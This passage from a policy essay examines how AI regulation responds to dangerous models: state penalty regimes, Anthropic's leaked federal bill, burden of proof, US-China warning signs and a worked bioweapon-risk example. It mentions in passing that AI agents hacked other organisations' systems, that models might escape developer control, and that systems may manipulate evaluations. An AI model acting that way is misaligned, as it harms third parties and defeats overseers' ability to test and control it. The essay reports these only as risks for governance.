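California and New York punish developers mainly for breaking procedural duties. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, but the low cap limits how proportionate it can be. New York's amended RAISE Act sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

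California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but in both states only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these fines. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a prohibited AI practice would be at least €35 million for the same company. The offences differ, and victims in California can still sue for their losses, but a state fine alone would hardly deter a company from a profitable release.

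The reporting deadlines are better matched to severity. California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company can meet these deadlines without knowing how bad the incident will turn out to be, which helps when the first signs are unclear.

Federal measures have been weaker still. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of certain frontier models before release, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for breaking it. *Trump's 'morally binding'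 AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) adds that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. CeSIA also said that November's Paris declaration lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would have allowed a much stronger response but made it hard to use. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of exceeding California's harm thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

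The Commerce Department would have to take its case to a federal court in Washington, D.C. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent risk. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Courts often weigh both harms before granting an emergency order, and a judge might do so anyway, but it is strange to require a proportionality test that mentions only one.

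The word "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle. Last summer AI agents from several companies hacked or probed other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's finding that none of the reported incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the draft was about future risk, Commerce could have used such an incident as evidence, but it would still have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent.

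Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the general approach. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the draft with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

The comparison with American workplace safety law arguably weakens the case for Anthropic's draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that under that law the government can obtain a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants AI law to work the same way, with the government taking a model down first and arguing about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent.

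Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse. Earlier in the summer, federal export controls shut down two of its most advanced models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mowshowitz also thinks that episode did lasting damage, and would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would also let the government block the deployment of risky models.

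Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds too. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". That would be a much lower threshold for holding a model back than an imminent catastrophe.

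### Who has to prove what

In a doubtful case, the burden of proof often determines the response more than the wording of the red line does.

| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, as applied to Astra | OpenAI must be able to rule out that the model has reached it | Stricter controls apply |
| Assurance proposal in Noema | The developer must show the authorities that its system will not cross a red line | The developer may not proceed |
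| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state's attorney general must prove a violation | The developer pays no fine |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Commerce must prove a foreseeable and imminent risk | The model stays available |
| Export controls of summer 2026 | Officials did not have to prove their case in court first | The models stay offline |
| Self-defence | The state that used force must prove an armed attack | Its use of force is unlawful |

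Responses that are harsher or harder to undo should require more proof. An inspector's reasonable suspicion should be enough for a five-day hold, since a mistake would delay the developer by five days. A permanent ban needs much better evidence. Anthropic's draft would require strong proof for every order to block a model, however short the block, while the export controls were drastic but required no proof in court.

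A capability threshold suits short holds well because a test result can justify a hold immediately. For a longer ban, a regulator should also estimate how much harm the model could cause, which she would have had time to do by then.

### Shared warning signs between states

A regulator can order a company to stop, but no authority can reliably order the United States or China to do so. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on when to slow down instead of on how fast AI may develop. They would choose warning signs that a dangerous capability is getting closer. If those signs showed it approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, each side would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it.

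Wagman's suggested signs include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI systems do on their own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual growth in computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is in each side's interest. The Center for American Progress also thinks a deal requires mutual self-interest, not trust.

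The strongest part of the proposal is that governments would choose their response before they needed it. A government that finds a surprising surge in a rival's computing power will probably think more clearly if a treaty already specifies that it should request an explanation and then a pause.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and has a graded system of its own. The task force puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" for closer monitoring, and asks its members to take countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that even grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The method would be harder to use against the United States or China, whose economies other countries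 cannot easily avoid.

Wagman's warning signs are also ambiguous. More computing power might mean that a country is training a dangerous model, or just that more people are using its chatbots. Governments have misread ambiguous signs before. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. An AI agreement would need a similar system of notices and a better way of getting them to the people monitoring the warning signs.

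The greatest danger is that a government treats a capability as an attack. Australia's attorney-general argued in 2017 that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself, and noted that a cyberattack could begin in a split second. A nervous government could stretch this argument to cover a rival's model that can break into power grids, even though the ability to attack doesn't show a commitment to do so. Germany does not accept strikes on a prospective attacker before the attack has begun, and Brazil rejects preventive self-defence altogether.

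The Security Council faced a similar question in 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said would help Iraq build a bomb. The Council unanimously condemned the strike. By the same reasoning, a country that breaches an AI treaty by building a forbidden model would face countermeasures at most, unless it also used the model in an armed attack or was about to.

Progress on any such agreement may be slow. Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI in July 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks can't deliver even a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. That would be a bad time to choose a proportionate response,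 because governments would be frightened and under pressure to punish someone.

### A model past a weapons threshold

Suppose a developer has released a model through its website, and new tests show that it gives beginners more help with a biological weapon than a treaty allows. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer finds no sign of misuse in its records.

The developer is in breach of a capability rule as soon as the results arrive, whereas a rule against causing mass deaths has not been broken and requires no one to act. The developer could restrict biological questions that same day, but a regulator could not tell from the capability rule alone whether that is enough.

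A risk threshold can help with that decision. The earlier worked example had an invented limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added yearly chance of an attack. Assuming 10 attempts a year, it allowed a model to raise the chance of success per attempt from 1 to 11 in a million. Suppose Model A raises it to 13 in a million and Model B raises it to 201 in a million. Both fail the same capability test, but they need very different safeguards to get back under the limit:

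| Attempts a year | Share of added risk to remove, Model A | Share of added risk to remove, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | 99.5% |

With 10 attempts a year, slightly better filters would be enough for Model A. Model B would need filters that removed 95% of the added risk. If the developer couldn't show that its filters did this, it would have to withdraw the model, or at least its help with biology. The regulator still doesn't know the number of attempts, but she can tell that Model B needs strong safeguards even if there is only one.

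Existing law would do much less. With 10 attempts a year, Model B adds a 1 in 500 chance of an attack, 20 times the limit. A judge applying Anthropic's draft bill would probably not call that risk imminent, so the model would stay available. SB 53 would apparently not require an incident report, because nobody was injured. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards in its framework and failed to provide them, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

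Another state could respond to the breach with countermeasures, such as withholding technical help it had promised under the same treaty, but it could not lawfully bomb the data centre. It would struggle to show that its countermeasures were proportionate to an injury, since nobody has suffered one yet, and would have to justify them by the seriousness of the risk.

The developer can act quickly only because it still controls the model. If it had published the weights, no regulator could recall the copies, and even a well-graded response would come too late. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the model therefore needs a longer hold before release and better proof that it is below the threshold.
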